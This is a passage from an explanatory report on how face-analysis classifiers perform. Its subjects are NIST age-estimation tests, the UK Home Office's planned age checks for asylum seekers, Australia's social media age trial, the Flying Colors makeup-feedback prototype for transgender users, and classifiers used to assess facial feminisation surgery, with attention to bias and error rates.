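The best-known tests of age estimators come from NIST, the US standards institute. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) uses about 11 million photographs from US visa applications, arrests, border crossings and immigration offices. NIST keeps the evaluation open to new entries, and the August 2025 update covers 33 algorithms.

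An age estimator's average error is a poor guide to how well it performs on teenagers. On photographs from immigration offices, algorithms from the companies ROC and Neurotechnology both had a mean absolute error of 3.2 years for people aged 18 to 24. At a challenge age of 25, ROC's algorithm wrongly estimated that 1.3 percent of boys aged 14 to 17 were 25 or older, compared with 15.7 percent for Neurotechnology's.

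Thirty of the 33 algorithms made this mistake more often with girls than with boys. NIST measured only performance, so it did not find out why. The mistake also becomes much more common as teenagers approach 18. An algorithm from Cognitec, the German company that the Home Office later chose, estimated that 0.3 percent of 14-year-olds and 2.7 percent of 17-year-olds were 25 or over.

NIST uses region of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity instead of grading skin tone, partly because an estimator may also respond to features such as square jaws or high cheekbones. The next table gives the percentage of 17-year-olds estimated to be 25 or older for four of the algorithms.

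| Algorithm | Girls, East Africa | Girls, East Asia | Girls, Eastern Europe | Boys, East Africa | Boys, East Asia | Boys, Eastern Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitec | 8 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Regula | 7 | 1.3 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Yoti | 11 | 12 | 5 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Dermalog | 11 | 29 | 31 | 7 | 5.4 | 6 |

Some of these figures are uncertain by several points, but the larger differences are clear. Cognitec's and Regula's algorithms did worst on East African girls, while Dermalog's did much worse on girls from East Asia and Eastern Europe. Much of the gap looks like transfer error, because the algorithms should all have done worst on the same group if one region's faces were inherently harder to read. Later results support this. According to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*, average errors and demographic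 gaps were both falling among the newest algorithms in May 2026. Dermalog's latest entry had the lowest error rate, 1.7 percent, at a challenge age of 25, and Cognitec's had improved on East African women.

More varied data may not fix other errors. Hanaoka and colleagues ran the algorithms on 1,991 self-portraits by the artist Noah Kalina, who has photographed himself daily since 2000. The first six algorithms they tested nearly always overestimated his age, typically by about five years. Some people look old for their age, and a second photograph of him would not have corrected the error. The estimates also jumped from one day to the next, although his pose and camera barely changed. In a one-minute video of another man, the estimate changed as he smiled, frowned and talked.

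Picture quality matters too. Most algorithms did worse on the border photographs than on the office photographs. Officers take the border photographs with a webcam, often at an angle or in poor light.

### The Home Office plan

In July 2025, Angela Eagle, then the minister for border security and asylum, announced that the Home Office would test facial age estimation on asylum seekers whose age is disputed. The department had considered X-rays and scans but chose software, which it expected to be quicker and far cheaper. EIN's *Home Office to trial AI estimation tool for assessing age* reported that the government hoped to introduce the software into the asylum system by 2026. That date has slipped, and the Home Office signed a contract with Cognitec in May 2026. *Classified Before Heard* (Jha, November 2026) still describes testing through 2026 and use at the border in 2027.

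At present, immigration officers treat someone who claims to be a child as an adult only if two officers independently find that the person's appearance and demeanour "very strongly suggest" they are significantly over 18. If doubt remains, officers treat the person as a child and refer them to a local authority, where social workers often carry out a fuller assessment. Under the plan, officers who doubt a claimed age could compare their impression with the software's estimate, but they would still make the decision.

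The government has reason to look for help because officials sometimes make errors with the existing method. Biometric Update's *UK migrant age assessment errors intensify debate over biometric age estimation* reports that officials judged 1,885 people to be adults in the second half of 2025, and that 17 percent later turned out to be children. Only a little over half of the 1,885 received a full assessment, so the share of children among those assessed must have been higher. The Home Office also has to avoid mistaking adults for children and placing them in schools and homes with children.

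An estimator would help if it made officers reconsider a child they were about to treat as an adult. It would do harm if it overestimated the ages of the same children that officers do, because the officers would then become more confident in a wrong answer. The guide gives no figure for how often officers and the estimator make the same mistake.

### Tests on asylum seekers

The most detailed account of the testing is a leaked internal Home Office report from April 2025 on seven algorithms, obtained by Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit group of investigative journalists. The department had run the algorithms on 2.5 million images, mostly from visas and residence permits. Only a small subset showed asylum seekers. For about 500 people, the department had photographs from their first encounter with officials, which is when age disputes usually arise.

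Even the best supplier's algorithm estimated the average 17-year-old to be over 18. It did worse on female faces, and its average error for men and boys from sub-Saharan Africa was double that for other groups. For girls from the region, the average error was 4.6 years, enough to classify a 14-year-old as an adult. People from sub-Saharan Africa were the largest group in age disputes in 2025, so the software performed worst on the people officers would most often use it on. Lighthouse Reports could not tell whether the best supplier was Cognitec.

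The journalists therefore analysed NIST's results for the algorithm that Cognitec submitted in April 2026. With a threshold of 18, it classified more than two thirds of 16-year-olds as adults in border photographs and more than a third in office photographs. It classified more than half of West African 16-year-olds as adults, compared with less than a quarter of those from Eastern Europe. The algorithm did worse on boys in border photographs and on girls in office photographs.

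These results do not cover everyone who reaches the UK. The regions NIST (2026) lists include Sudan, Somalia, Ethiopia and Afghanistan, but not Eritrea or any country in the Middle East. The Home Office says it has tested leading algorithms across ethnicities and both genders and will test them further, but its guide gives no results by nationality.

A buffer would protect many more children. On office photographs, the earlier Cognitec algorithm put only 1.6 percent of 16-year-olds at 25 or over. But it also put only 12.5 percent of 20-year-olds in that range, so officers who relied on a challenge age of 25 would have to treat seven out of eight 20-year-olds as possible children. A government that wants to stop adults from posing as children may find that hard to accept. The guide says the software can allow a margin of error like the one officers apply, but does not give a number.

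A buffer would not make the software fair either. Lighthouse Reports calculated that at a threshold of 18, the newer algorithm was more than twice as likely to misclassify a 16-year-old from West Africa as it was to misclassify one from Eastern Europe. At a threshold of 24, it made fewer mistakes overall, but the disparity grew to more than ten times. The invented example with two groups shows the same effect.

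### Trauma, malnutrition and missing documents

Several organisations object that asylum seekers' faces may have aged differently from those in the training data. In *UK Home Office should halt AI experiment on children seeking asylum* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked whether the results the government had called "promising" held for people whose faces showed the effects of trauma, and requested a breakdown by age, gender and country of origin.

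According to Lighthouse Reports, the leaked report says that stress from trauma or travel can make asylum seekers look older, and that this seemed to affect the estimates. This could not be tested properly because photographs from the first encounter were routinely worse than photographs of the same people months later, so poor health and poor pictures might each explain the errors. Photographing new arrivals with good equipment would help to separate the two. Malnutrition could be one of the health problems, but the public guide discusses neither malnutrition nor trauma.

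The government treats missing documents as a reason to use the software, since officers have to decide somehow and some people do not know their own age. But missing documents also make the software harder to correct. Retraining on the affected group, which helped with Down syndrome, requires photographs of people whose ages are known. Asylum seekers with reliable birth certificates can supply these, but their ages are seldom disputed. For the rest, the only available age may be a social worker's judgement, and software trained on such judgements would learn to predict them rather than people's actual ages.

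The government's main reply to its critics is that the software will only assist officers. It told Lighthouse Reports that it had commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to review the tests independently, and that in uncertain cases people would always be treated as children until a further assessment. That promise depends on what counts as uncertain. If an officer thinks a boy looks 22 and the software estimates 23, no uncertainty has been recorded.

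Critics doubt that officers will treat the estimate as one clue among several. In Lighthouse Reports' *Asylum by Algorithm*, Anna Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch pointed to automation bias, people's tendency to trust a computer over their own judgement. Jha argues that calling the software "assistive" also keeps it outside most rules for high-risk AI, even though it would influence whether people enter the child or adult system.

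Outsiders have had little chance to check either side's claims. The Home Office refused a freedom of information request for the report that later leaked. It also disbanded its scientific committee on age assessment days before it announced the plan. Tim Cole, a medical statistician who had sat on the committee, suspected it was disbanded because its members "would have been quite damning about it". In October 2026, the campaign group Foxglove complained in *Email Shabana Mahmood* that the Home Secretary was still refusing to publish the plan's impact assessments.

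### Australia's minimum age for social media

Since December 2025, Australians have had to be at least 16 to hold an account on the major social media platforms. Before the law took effect, the government paid for a trial of ways to check age. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial* (2025) tested age estimators from 13 vendors about 28,000 times and concluded that they could work in Australia. The best had a mean absolute error of 1.3 to 1.5 years, about half that of many algorithms in NIST's tests, though the two tests used different people and photographs.

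That is still a large error for a limit of 16. If the errors average 1.4 years and again follow a bell curve centred on zero, the software classifies 28 percent of people who turn 15 today as 16 or older, and 28 percent of those who turn 17 as under 16. According to the trial's report, anyone who expects an estimator to enforce an exact age limit misunderstands the technology. Operators must either accept the errors or add a buffer, which means some people over the limit will need another way to prove their age.

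The report found that some systems were less accurate for older adults, non-Caucasian users, and people who looked female and were close to an age limit. It also noted that vendors' training data included too few Indigenous people. But it described the estimators as "broadly consistent across demographic groups" and found no significant evidence of a systematic difference in error rates by skin tone.

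Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial's statement on bias called into question in data analysis* reports that The Guardian re-examined the trial's data and disagreed. The newspaper found that the software was less accurate for people of Indigenous or south-east Asian background. Younger people from these groups were more likely to pass as over the age limit, and older ones were more likely to fail. The trial had released the raw data but not accuracy by background.

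Both findings could be correct, because skin tone and ancestry group people differently. Someone from Vietnam may have much the same skin tone as someone from Greece. If the software is less accurate for one of those groups, averaging its results by skin tone will partly hide the difference. *Gender Shades* had good reasons to classify people by skin tone instead of race, but the Australian dispute shows that an audit by skin tone alone can miss a group.

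Tony Allen, who directed the trial, told Biometric Update that his team had helped the journalists understand the data and welcomed their analysis. He said the report had not covered everything that could be learned from the data. A spokesperson for eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, said the tools needed continued retraining, especially for ages 13 to 15 and for the range of ethnicities in Australia.

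### Challenging a wrong estimate

Mistaking a child for an adult has opposite effects in the two countries. An Australian 14-year-old whom the software takes for 18 keeps an account that she should not have under the law, and she has no reason to complain. A 14-year-old asylum seeker whom officials take for an adult may have to share a bedroom with adult strangers, and may be detained or removed from the country. She also loses the right to have a responsible adult present at her asylum interview.

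Australian teenagers have reason to complain when the estimate of their age is too low. The Age Check Certification Scheme found that several vendors' systems could automatically start a second check when the estimate fell close to the age limit. Options for this check included an identity document, parental controls and a check with the user's mobile phone company. A 17-year-old whose age is estimated at 15 could then correct the error without going to court, provided that the platform offers another check and she can pass it. Someone without identity documents has fewer ways to correct an error.

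Jha explains that young people in the UK have no right to appeal the officers' first decision. They can challenge it only through judicial review, in which a court examines whether the decision was lawful. The officers usually decide before the young person has spoken to a lawyer. In 2021, the UK Supreme Court upheld the policy in a case brought by an Eritrean asylum seeker. It held that people should challenge mistaken decisions individually instead of challenging the policy as a whole.

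Local authorities provide a more practical remedy when a case reaches them. In a sample examined by government inspectors, local authorities had reassessed 29 people whom the Home Office had treated as adults and found that 22 were children. These were disputed cases, so the figure is not an error rate for all decisions. Unlike the officers' first look, a full assessment draws on more than appearance, so it is also a better check than Giggle's second look at a selfie. But it happens after officials have treated the young person as an adult, and a 17-year-old may turn 18 before anyone corrects the mistake.

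## Flying Colors: makeup feedback for transgender people in Tokyo

Flying Colors, a prototype from the University of Tokyo, was meant for transgender people to use on their own faces. In the earlier cases, someone else, such as a company, a government or a doctor, decided to run the software. *Exploring a Makeup Support System for Transgender Passing* (Chong et al., 2021) describes how the prototype puts virtual makeup on a picture of the user and reports how far the makeup moves a gender classifier towards the label the user wants.

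"Flying Colors" tested makeup feedback software with 15 people in Tokyo and concluded that such software could help with passing in the right context and under strict conditions. The US transgender people whom Hamidi and colleagues interviewed were much more negative, but they were mostly discussing systems that classify people without asking. The Tokyo study's main weakness is that it did not check whether a higher score changed how other people saw the wearer.

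### From online communities to virtual makeup

Chong and colleagues found the need for such a tool in online communities, where transgender people ask others how they come across and what they could change. Anyone who asks has to show their face to whoever is reading, and the replies may be flattering, cruel or contradictory. The need exists outside Japan too. *U.S. transgender women's preferences for microeconomic interventions*, a study of ways to reduce HIV risk, reports interviews with transgender women about the support they wanted. Nearly all valued help with their appearance, from makeup classes to hair removal. One 27-year-old said it is hard to work out how to dress and do makeup without having been raised as a woman.

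Makeup is a sensible place to start because it is cheap and washes off. Virtual makeup is easier to try because the user doesn't need to own the products or know how to apply them. In Flying Colors, the classifier scores the user's face with and without the virtual makeup, and the program reports the difference. Both versions have the same pose, lighting and hair, so only the makeup can have changed the score. With real makeup, the user would have to take a second photograph, and differences in pose or lighting could also change the score.

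The researchers trained their classifier on the faces labelled "Asian" in a public dataset. This should reduce one source of transfer error, because a classifier trained mainly on white celebrities may be unreliable on Japanese faces. But "Asian" covers people who look very different from one another. The restriction also doesn't address the fact that the users are transgender, while most people in a general face dataset presumably are not.

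Flying Colors can also recommend makeup. It searches through possible looks for ones that raise the user's score, so the user doesn't need to have a look in mind.

### The difference formula

The feedback is one score minus another:

Feedback = P(desired gender, with makeup) − P(desired gender, without makeup)

P is the classifier's score for the gender the user wants others to see. If a trans woman's picture scores 0.35 for "female" without makeup and 0.50 with it, the feedback is +0.15. For a trans man, P is the score for "male". The two scores add up to 1, so the same change in the picture would give him −0.15.

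The user sees only the change in score, so someone who starts at 0.02 doesn't have to read that number. They can still infer something about their starting score, because feedback of +0.60, for example, is possible only if it was 0.40 or lower.

Chong and colleagues also thought that bias in the classifier would have little effect on the difference between the scores before and after makeup, because the same error would affect both scores and cancel out when one was subtracted from the other. This is true of the simplest kind of bias. Suppose a classifier scores every trans woman 0.10 too low. A woman whose score should rise from 0.40 to 0.55 sees it rise from 0.30 to 0.45 instead, and the feedback is +0.15 either way.

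Classifiers don't usually add up evidence on that scale, however. A neural network with two labels typically computes a number that can be as large or as small as it likes, and then squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. The unsqueezed number corresponds to the log-odds:

Log-odds = ln(P / (1 − P))

A score of 0.50 has log-odds of 0, and scores of 0.02 and 0.98 have log-odds of about −3.9 and +3.9. Adding one unit to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The table shows the feedback five people would get if makeup added exactly one unit to each person's log-odds.

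| Score without makeup | Score with makeup | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.05 | +0.03 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | +0.20 |
| 0.50 | 0.73 | +0.23 |
| 0.80 | 0.92 | +0.12 |
| 0.98 | 0.99 | +0.01 |

The makeup has the same effect on the network's evidence in every row, but the feedback is seven times as large in the third row as in the first. If a woman should have scored 0.50 before makeup but bias lowered her score to 0.02, subtracting that score from her score with makeup would leave the bias in place and make her makeup look almost useless.

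The formula also gives similar feedback to people in opposite situations. Someone who starts at 0.98 can gain at most 0.02, however good the makeup is. Someone who starts at 0.02 may gain about as little because the classifier gives the other label such a high score. A user who sees "+0.02" can't tell whether their score is near the top or the bottom of the scale.

A designer could instead report the change in log-odds, which would be one unit in every row. That would cancel any bias that adds the same amount of log-odds to each picture of a person. But if a starting score of 0.02 is correct, meaning that 2 percent of strangers would see a woman, then a rise to 5 percent is small, and the user ought to know that. The change in log-odds is more useful than the change in score only when the starting score is wrong, so the designer has to know how far to trust that score. Subtracting the scores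 was supposed to make this unnecessary.

The argument from bias works better for the recommendations. The search compares different looks on the same face, so they all have the same starting score. The look with the largest difference therefore also has the highest final score and the largest change in log-odds. A bias that shifts all of a person's scores in the same direction can shrink the numbers without changing which look ranks first.

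### Scores that barely move

How much the starting point matters in practice depends on how often scores lie near 0 or 1. In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018), Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues ran portraits of parliamentarians through a commercial IBM classifier that has long since been replaced. It gave almost all the lighter-skinned women an extremely high score for "female", and almost all the darker-skinned women an extremely high score for either "female" or "male".

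The researchers then lightened or darkened the skin in the pictures to see whether skin tone caused the errors. With one of their two methods, lightening changed the scores of 86.6 percent of the darker-skinned women by no more than 0.1. Scores that had been above 0.9 for "male" hardly changed. Muthukumar and colleagues concluded that skin tone by itself matters little. They may well be right, but a score that falls from 0.99 to 0.91 has also changed by less than 0.1, even though its log-odds have fallen by more than two units. Some effects that looked negligible may therefore have been larger before the network compressed them into scores between 0 and 1.

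The experiment changed skin tone, not makeup, and used a different classifier from Flying Colors. If the Tokyo classifier also gave mostly extreme scores, many users would have seen scores close to zero whatever makeup they wore. A developer can check for this by counting how many users start below 0.05 or above 0.95.

### Makeup as a cue for "female"

Makeup can change a classifier's label. For *Impact of Facial Cosmetics on Automatic Gender and Age Estimation Algorithms* (2014), Chen, Dantcheva and Ross collected pictures from YouTube tutorials in which 30 men made themselves up to look like women and 32 women made themselves up to look like men. They used two pictures of each person before the makeup and two after, cropped them to the face, and tested three programs on them. The table shows how often the label changed after the makeup, counting only the pictures that a program had labelled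 correctly before it.

| Program | Men made up as women | Women made up as men |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed commercial program | 39 of 41 (95%) | 39 of 64 (61%) |
| AdaBoost, trained by the researchers | 33 of 47 (70%) | 30 of 34 (88%) |
| OpenBR, a free toolkit | 25 of 33 (76%) | 22 of 46 (48%) |

The programs are old, and the makeup was much heavier than everyday wear. The men covered their skin with foundation to hide facial hair before adding eye and lip makeup. The women reduced the contrast around their eyes and lips, shaded the nose and drew on beards or moustaches. Two of the three programs changed their labels less often for the women. Chen and colleagues suggested that makeup hides masculine features more easily than it creates them. If so, a tool like Flying Colors would be less useful to trans men. They also called the practice "spoofing" because they were concerned with security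 systems, but the word doesn't fit a trans woman who wears makeup so that people will see her as she is.

Later work gives a less welcome explanation for such results: a classifier may treat makeup itself as a sign that someone is a woman. *Gender-From-Iris or Gender-From-Mascara?* (2017) examined a set of eye pictures used to train software meant to tell gender from iris texture. Just over 60 percent of the women's pictures showed mascara or eyeliner, and none of the men's did. A network trained on such pictures correctly classified a larger share of the women with makeup than of those without it. The researchers concluded that mascara in the data makes it hard to know how much a classifier has learned from the iris and how much from the mascara.

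Classifiers that use the whole face show similar signs. Muthukumar and colleagues looked for the smallest part of a picture that was enough for their own network to label it "female". This was usually the lips, eyes and cheeks, with the lips pink or red. They had trained the network on celebrities, who wear more makeup in photographs than most people do. *Canonical Saliency Maps* (2021) describes a gender classifier that relied mostly on the corners of the eyes. The researchers tested it on a few pictures of people with and without eye makeup. Men's "male" scores were always lower with the makeup, sometimes by enough to change the label. Women's "female" scores were lower without it, but the difference was smaller.

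Subtraction cannot remove this bias, because it affects what the difference measures. If a classifier has learned to associate lipstick with "female", lipstick will raise a trans woman's score whether or not it changes how anyone sees her. The feedback would be encouraging and repeatable, but it would mainly reflect the lipstick.

Recommendations are more exposed to this problem than feedback on a look the user has chosen, because a search tends to pick looks that the classifier overrates. Suppose 200 looks would have the same effect on human viewers, and the classifier's estimate for each is off by a random amount, typically about 5 points. The best-scoring look will then appear about 14 points better than the average one. Searching through more looks would widen this gap.

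### Fifteen participants

On average, participants rated their agreement with the feedback at 4.8 out of 7 and the recommendations at 5.3. If the scale ran from 1 to 7, its midpoint was 4, so agreement with the feedback was only slightly above neutral. The average is also imprecise because there were only 15 participants. If individual ratings typically varied by about 1.5 points, the margin of error would be about 0.8 in either direction, which would extend down to about the midpoint.

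The two ratings measure different things, so the higher one for the recommendations doesn't show that they worked better than the feedback. A person can like a recommended look because it suits her, even if the classifier is wrong about its effect. Participants may also have rated the prototype generously because researchers had built it for people like them.

Agreement with the feedback is closer to a test of accuracy, since it compares the software's output with a human judgement, but that judgement came from the person wearing the makeup. People who worry about passing may be poor judges of how strangers see them, which is part of the reason for wanting a tool like this. If the software had detected something its users had missed, they would sometimes have disagreed with it, so a rating of 7 would not have been a good sign. The average of 4.8 could therefore mean either that the feedback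 corrected people's impressions or that it was unreliable.

Seven participants were curious about their raw score, which Flying Colors left out. They had good reason to be, since without it they couldn't tell which end of the scale a result of "+0.02" came from. But some users would see a low score that might be wrong, and bias affects the raw score in full. Trans men would be especially at risk if the classifier resembled the commercial ones that Scheuerman and colleagues tested. Showing the raw score would be easier to defend if the developers had first compared it with human viewers' answers, and if users could choose whether to see it.

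### People who already test themselves

Six of the 15 participants had already tested themselves with gender classifiers before the study. Chong and colleagues name Microsoft's classifier as one of the tools for this purpose. One participant had repurposed FaceApp, a photo app with a filter that redraws a face as another gender. These people were using software made for other purposes, with no guidance on what its output meant for someone like them. Anyone who objects to Flying Colors has to compare it with this practice as well as with having no classifier.

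FaceApp meets a somewhat different need from a score, because it shows people a changed picture of themselves. In Who What Wear's *FaceApp Isn't Just for Fun Filters*, Bernie Wagenblast, the voice of the New York subway's announcements, describes uploading a selfie in 2017 after watching a comedy show use the filter on football players. She had known all her life that she was a woman, but this was the first time she had seen a realistic picture of herself as one. Flying Colors also shows its users a changed picture of themselves, so some of its appeal may come from the virtual makeup rather than the classifier. The study's ratings can't separate the two. A version that showed the makeup without feedback would have been a useful comparison.

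The longest public record of self-testing is *in transitu*, a project by the Danish artist Ada Ada Ada about how algorithms classify gender. Each week of her transition, she has posted a bare-chested picture on Instagram to find out when the platform would start treating her nipples as female and therefore forbidden. Ten weeks in, she began adding results from gender classifiers, including Microsoft's, Amazon's and Face++. 404 Media's *When Does Instagram Decide a Nipple Becomes Female?* reports that Instagram first removed one of the pictures in 2023, more than a year into the project. Nobody outside the company knows whether a person or a program made that decision.

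*Performing Profiling* (Pold, 2024) reports that the classifiers often labelled Ada Ada Ada female, but the results varied between services and from week to week. Hormones change a face slowly, so most of the weekly variation must have had other causes. She joked that the rule seemed to be male for short hair, female for long hair, and half male and half female for hair that was long on only one side. She later experimented with clothing, lighting and poses.

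Her results show how someone who tests real makeup with two selfies can easily be misled. If she also changes her hair or stands nearer the window, that may change the score, and she will credit the makeup. Flying Colors avoids this by changing a single picture. But its users learn only how makeup affects that picture, and the same look might help them less at another angle or in another light.

Self-testers also depend on products that companies can discontinue. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire its gender classifier, according to 404 Media. A user who moved to another service would have to start again, because a score of 0.80 from one classifier is not equivalent to 0.80 from another.

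Some people now ask general chatbots instead. Futurism describes women who upload photographs to ChatGPT and ask how they could be more attractive. One of them, a 32-year-old Australian, explained that people bring their own biases to such questions. A chatbot learns from what people write, so it almost certainly has some of their biases too, and it may answer the same question differently the next time. But unlike a bare score, it can explain its advice and take account of what the user likes.

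### A machine one can blame

The Tokyo study lists privacy as one of three advantages of software over human advisers. A user can experiment alone, without coming out to a shop assistant or posting a photo of their face on a forum. This matters to people whose pictures could otherwise end up in a collection like the HRT Transgender Dataset. But the software is private only if the picture stays on the user's device. Sending a selfie to a commercial classifier gives it to a company, which may reserve the right to reuse it.

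Another advantage is consistency. Friends may say what they think a person wants to hear, and their opinion may depend on their mood or on how long they have known her. A classifier gives the same picture the same score every time, so a user can compare ten looks without tiring a friend. But if the classifier overrates lipstick, it will do so every time, and the user has no second opinion that would reveal the error.

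The third advantage is that the user can blame a disappointing result on bad software, whereas a friend's criticism may hurt her and damage the friendship. One of Hamidi and colleagues' interviewees would have dismissed a machine's mistake in the same way, but more of them expected a machine's mistake to hurt more than a person's.

Both reactions make sense, but they favor opposite designs for such a tool. The more a user trusts the score, the more useful it is and the more a low one will hurt. If she trusts only high scores, a low one can't hurt her, but she can become overconfident. A trans woman who wrongly believes that strangers will take her for a cisgender woman may go somewhere she would otherwise avoid as unsafe. Being able to blame the machine protects a user best when the result has no such consequences, for instance when she is choosing between two lipsticks at home.

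### Dependence, distress and narrower choices

Chong and colleagues also considered how their tool could harm users, who might come to depend on it and feel unable to go out until their makeup scored well enough. The design has no natural stopping point, because there is nearly always another look to try and a slightly higher score to reach. An app could limit the number of tries or stop giving feedback once someone has chosen a look, but both would make it less useful to people who use it sensibly.

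Distress is a related risk. *Condom-Protected Sex and Minority Stress*, a study of transgender men and women in Brazil, describes worry about passing as a form of rumination, a habit of dwelling on oneself that can damage mental health. Participants who worried more about passing were less likely to use condoms. This association doesn't show that the worry caused the behaviour, and the study did not involve classifiers. It does suggest that repeated checking may do the most harm to the people most likely to use a passing score. The paper adds that the pressure to pass can distress even people who reject the idea of passing. An app that measures passing might increase this pressure.

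The search for higher scores could also narrow people's choices. If the classifier associates "female" with red lips and strong eye makeup, it will recommend them to everyone, including women who dislike them. Many cisgender women wear no makeup, and strangers still see them as women. Muthukumar and colleagues were troubled that their classifier had learned the stereotype that women wear lip makeup. A system that tells transgender women to follow that stereotype reinforces it. The system could instead let the user first choose a range of looks she likes, then search only within it. The best score would probably be lower, but she would be more likely to wear the result.

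The difference formula is of little use to people who want to look androgynous, because it rewards movement towards one of two labels. They could aim for a score of 0.50, but that only means the classifier rates both labels as equally likely, and a blurred photograph might get the same score. Lutz's *Gender Affirming Makeup* describes an MIT project that would have let users add feminine, masculine or androgynous traits. The tool would have listed the products they needed and guided them as they applied the makeup. According to the project page, the work is on indefinite hold because of COVID-19.

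The remaining danger is that someone other than the user will want the score. An employer could tell a transgender worker to reach a certain number before she meets customers, or use the software to choose between applicants. The classifier and formula would be the same as in the private version, but the worker could no longer ignore a bad result, so being able to blame the machine would not help her. Applicants to Giggle were in much the same position. Keeping the score on the user's device and giving no certificate or shareable result would make this harder for employers, but they could still buy their own classifier.

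### Whether other people see a difference

Research on human perception gives the strongest reason to expect that Flying Colors could work. Russell (2009), in *A sex difference in facial contrast and its exaggeration by cosmetics*, measured controlled photographs and found that women's eyes and lips contrast more with the surrounding skin than men's. When he increased this contrast in an androgynous face, people tended to see a woman, and when he reduced it they tended to see a man. He also found that makeup consistently increased the contrast in women's faces. Makeup can therefore push human viewers and classifiers in the same direction.

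That is encouraging, but besides the direction of the effect, a user needs to know which of two looks works better and whether the improvement is large enough to notice. People and software may disagree on these points. Chen and colleagues warned that human and machine judgements of faces can differ considerably, especially when the software has only a cropped face. Strangers also see hair, clothes and movement, and hear a voice. Russell's androgynous face was a borderline case, where a small change has the greatest effect. Makeup may change very few minds about a person whom nearly everyone already sees as a man or as a woman. Heavy makeup might even draw a stranger's attention to features they would otherwise have overlooked, while the classifier's score kept rising.

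Chong and colleagues did not test this, and no published follow-up appears to have done so. Later papers on makeup technology mention the study mainly as background. *It Feels Like Taking a Gamble* (2022), on makeup for people with visual impairments, lists it among tools for marginalised groups, and *More than One Step at a Time* (2025), on feedback for makeup routines without sight, cites it. Toby Chong, the study's first author, later worked on making virtual makeup look realistic, according to a SIGGRAPH Asia biography.

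Makeup on a screen may not look like the same products on skin, a separate problem that more realistic makeup would solve. Science Tokyo's *Describe the vibe, see the look* (2026) presents a system that projects makeup colours onto the user's face under realistic lighting. Users describe a mood or style in their own words, and the system learns their preferences as they use it. This is close to what some of the Tokyo participants had asked for, and it would help with narrow recommendations, but it would not show whether strangers see the wearer's gender differently.

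The missing test would be fairly simple. Researchers would photograph transgender volunteers with and without the makeup that the software recommends, and show each picture to people who have not seen the other one. They would then compare the change in the share of viewers who answer "woman" or "man" with the change in the software's score. Measuring one volunteer's change to within about 5 percentage points might take about 770 viewers per picture. With many volunteers, researchers could use far fewer viewers per picture and still learn whether the two changes are correlated. Researchers have since made a similar comparison between voice scores and listeners' judgements.

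The test should also include looks that the software rates poorly and looks chosen by a makeup artist. If the recommended looks changed viewers' answers no more than the others did, the search would have added nothing to ordinary makeup advice. If they did better, developers could use the results to calibrate the feedback, so that "+0.10" meant about one more viewer in ten would see the gender the user wanted. This would require enough transgender volunteers of different ages and appearances, because a figure that was right on average could still be wrong for the people the classifier handles worst.

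## Classifiers as a measure of facial feminisation surgery

Flying Colors never tested whether strangers and software respond to the same changes in a face. Facial feminisation surgeons have come closer, because they photograph patients before and after the operation. Since 2020 they have shown these photographs to gender classifiers and to members of the public, and on average both respond strongly to the surgery. Patients are also much happier with their faces afterwards. But there is little evidence that the patients whose labels change are the ones who end up satisfied.

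### The operation and its judges

Facial feminisation surgery is a group of operations on the bone and soft tissue of the face. The surgeon may set back the forehead, lower the hairline, reshape the nose, narrow the jaw and chin, and shave down the Adam's apple. Hormones change the skin and fat but leave the bone largely unchanged. Barnett, Choe and colleagues (2023), in *Facial Feminization Surgery*, a review for surgeons, credit Douglas Ousterhout with pioneering the surgery in 1983 and say a typical operation takes six to eight hours. They give the surgery two aims. The first, which is the only one a classifier can at best measure, is that other people recognise the patient as a woman. The second is that she feels less dysphoria and more satisfaction with her face.

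Surgeons have mostly assessed the results of facial feminisation surgery themselves. Miller, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Defining Outcomes in Facial Gender-Affirming Surgery*, reviewed 232 publications and found doctors' assessments in 64.5 percent of them but patients' assessments in only 42 percent. A validated questionnaire was used in 26 of the publications. Private insurers have cited inconsistent measurement as a reason to restrict coverage, so patients also have a stake in better measurement.

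Surgeons have an interest in finding that their operations worked. Patients' ratings tend to be so high that they barely separate one surgeon from another, with an average of 89 percent in the 35 publications that reported satisfaction as a number. A classifier is consistent, has no stake in the result, and costs very little to run on every patient in every hospital.

### Twenty patients and four neural networks

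Chen, Lu and colleagues (2020) called *Facial Recognition Neural Networks Confirm Success of Facial Feminization Surgery* the first study of its kind. They took standardised pictures, from the front and the side, of 20 transgender women before and after surgery on both bone and soft tissue. They added pictures of cisgender men and women for comparison and gave all 120 images to four publicly available neural networks trained to classify gender.

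The networks labelled the patients "female" 53 percent of the time before surgery and 98 percent of the time after it, the same rate as for the cisgender women. They labelled every cisgender man "male". By this measure, the operation had removed the whole difference between the patients and other women. The review by Barnett and colleagues gives 97 percent instead of 98, perhaps because of rounding. Four networks and 20 frontal pictures make 80 labels, and 78 out of 80 is 97.5 percent.

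Those 80 labels come from only 20 faces, so the study is smaller than it looks. Nearly every patient gets the label "female", so surgeons have little room to improve on the result and can't use the label to tell a good operation from a better one.

Before surgery, the networks already labelled these women "female" about half the time, yet the women still chose a long operation. Either strangers noticed something the networks did not detect, or the patients wanted more from surgery than a different label.

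### A lower success rate at Yale

A later study had less impressive results. Alper, Almeida and colleagues (2024), in *Perceived Age and Gender Perception Using Facial Recognition Software*, ran frontal pictures of 27 patients at Yale through Amazon's classifier. It labelled 13 of them (48 percent) "female" before surgery and 20 (74 percent) after it, which left seven women still labelled "male".

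With 27 patients, 74 percent is compatible with a true rate of about 55 to 87 percent, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap from 98 percent. The two studies had different surgeons, patients and software, any of which could be responsible. The kind of photograph may also matter. In 2019, Amazon's classifier labelled 91 percent of trans women's Instagram selfies "female", a higher rate than the Yale patients reached even after surgery. People choose the hair, makeup and angle in a selfie, whereas surgeons standardise the view.

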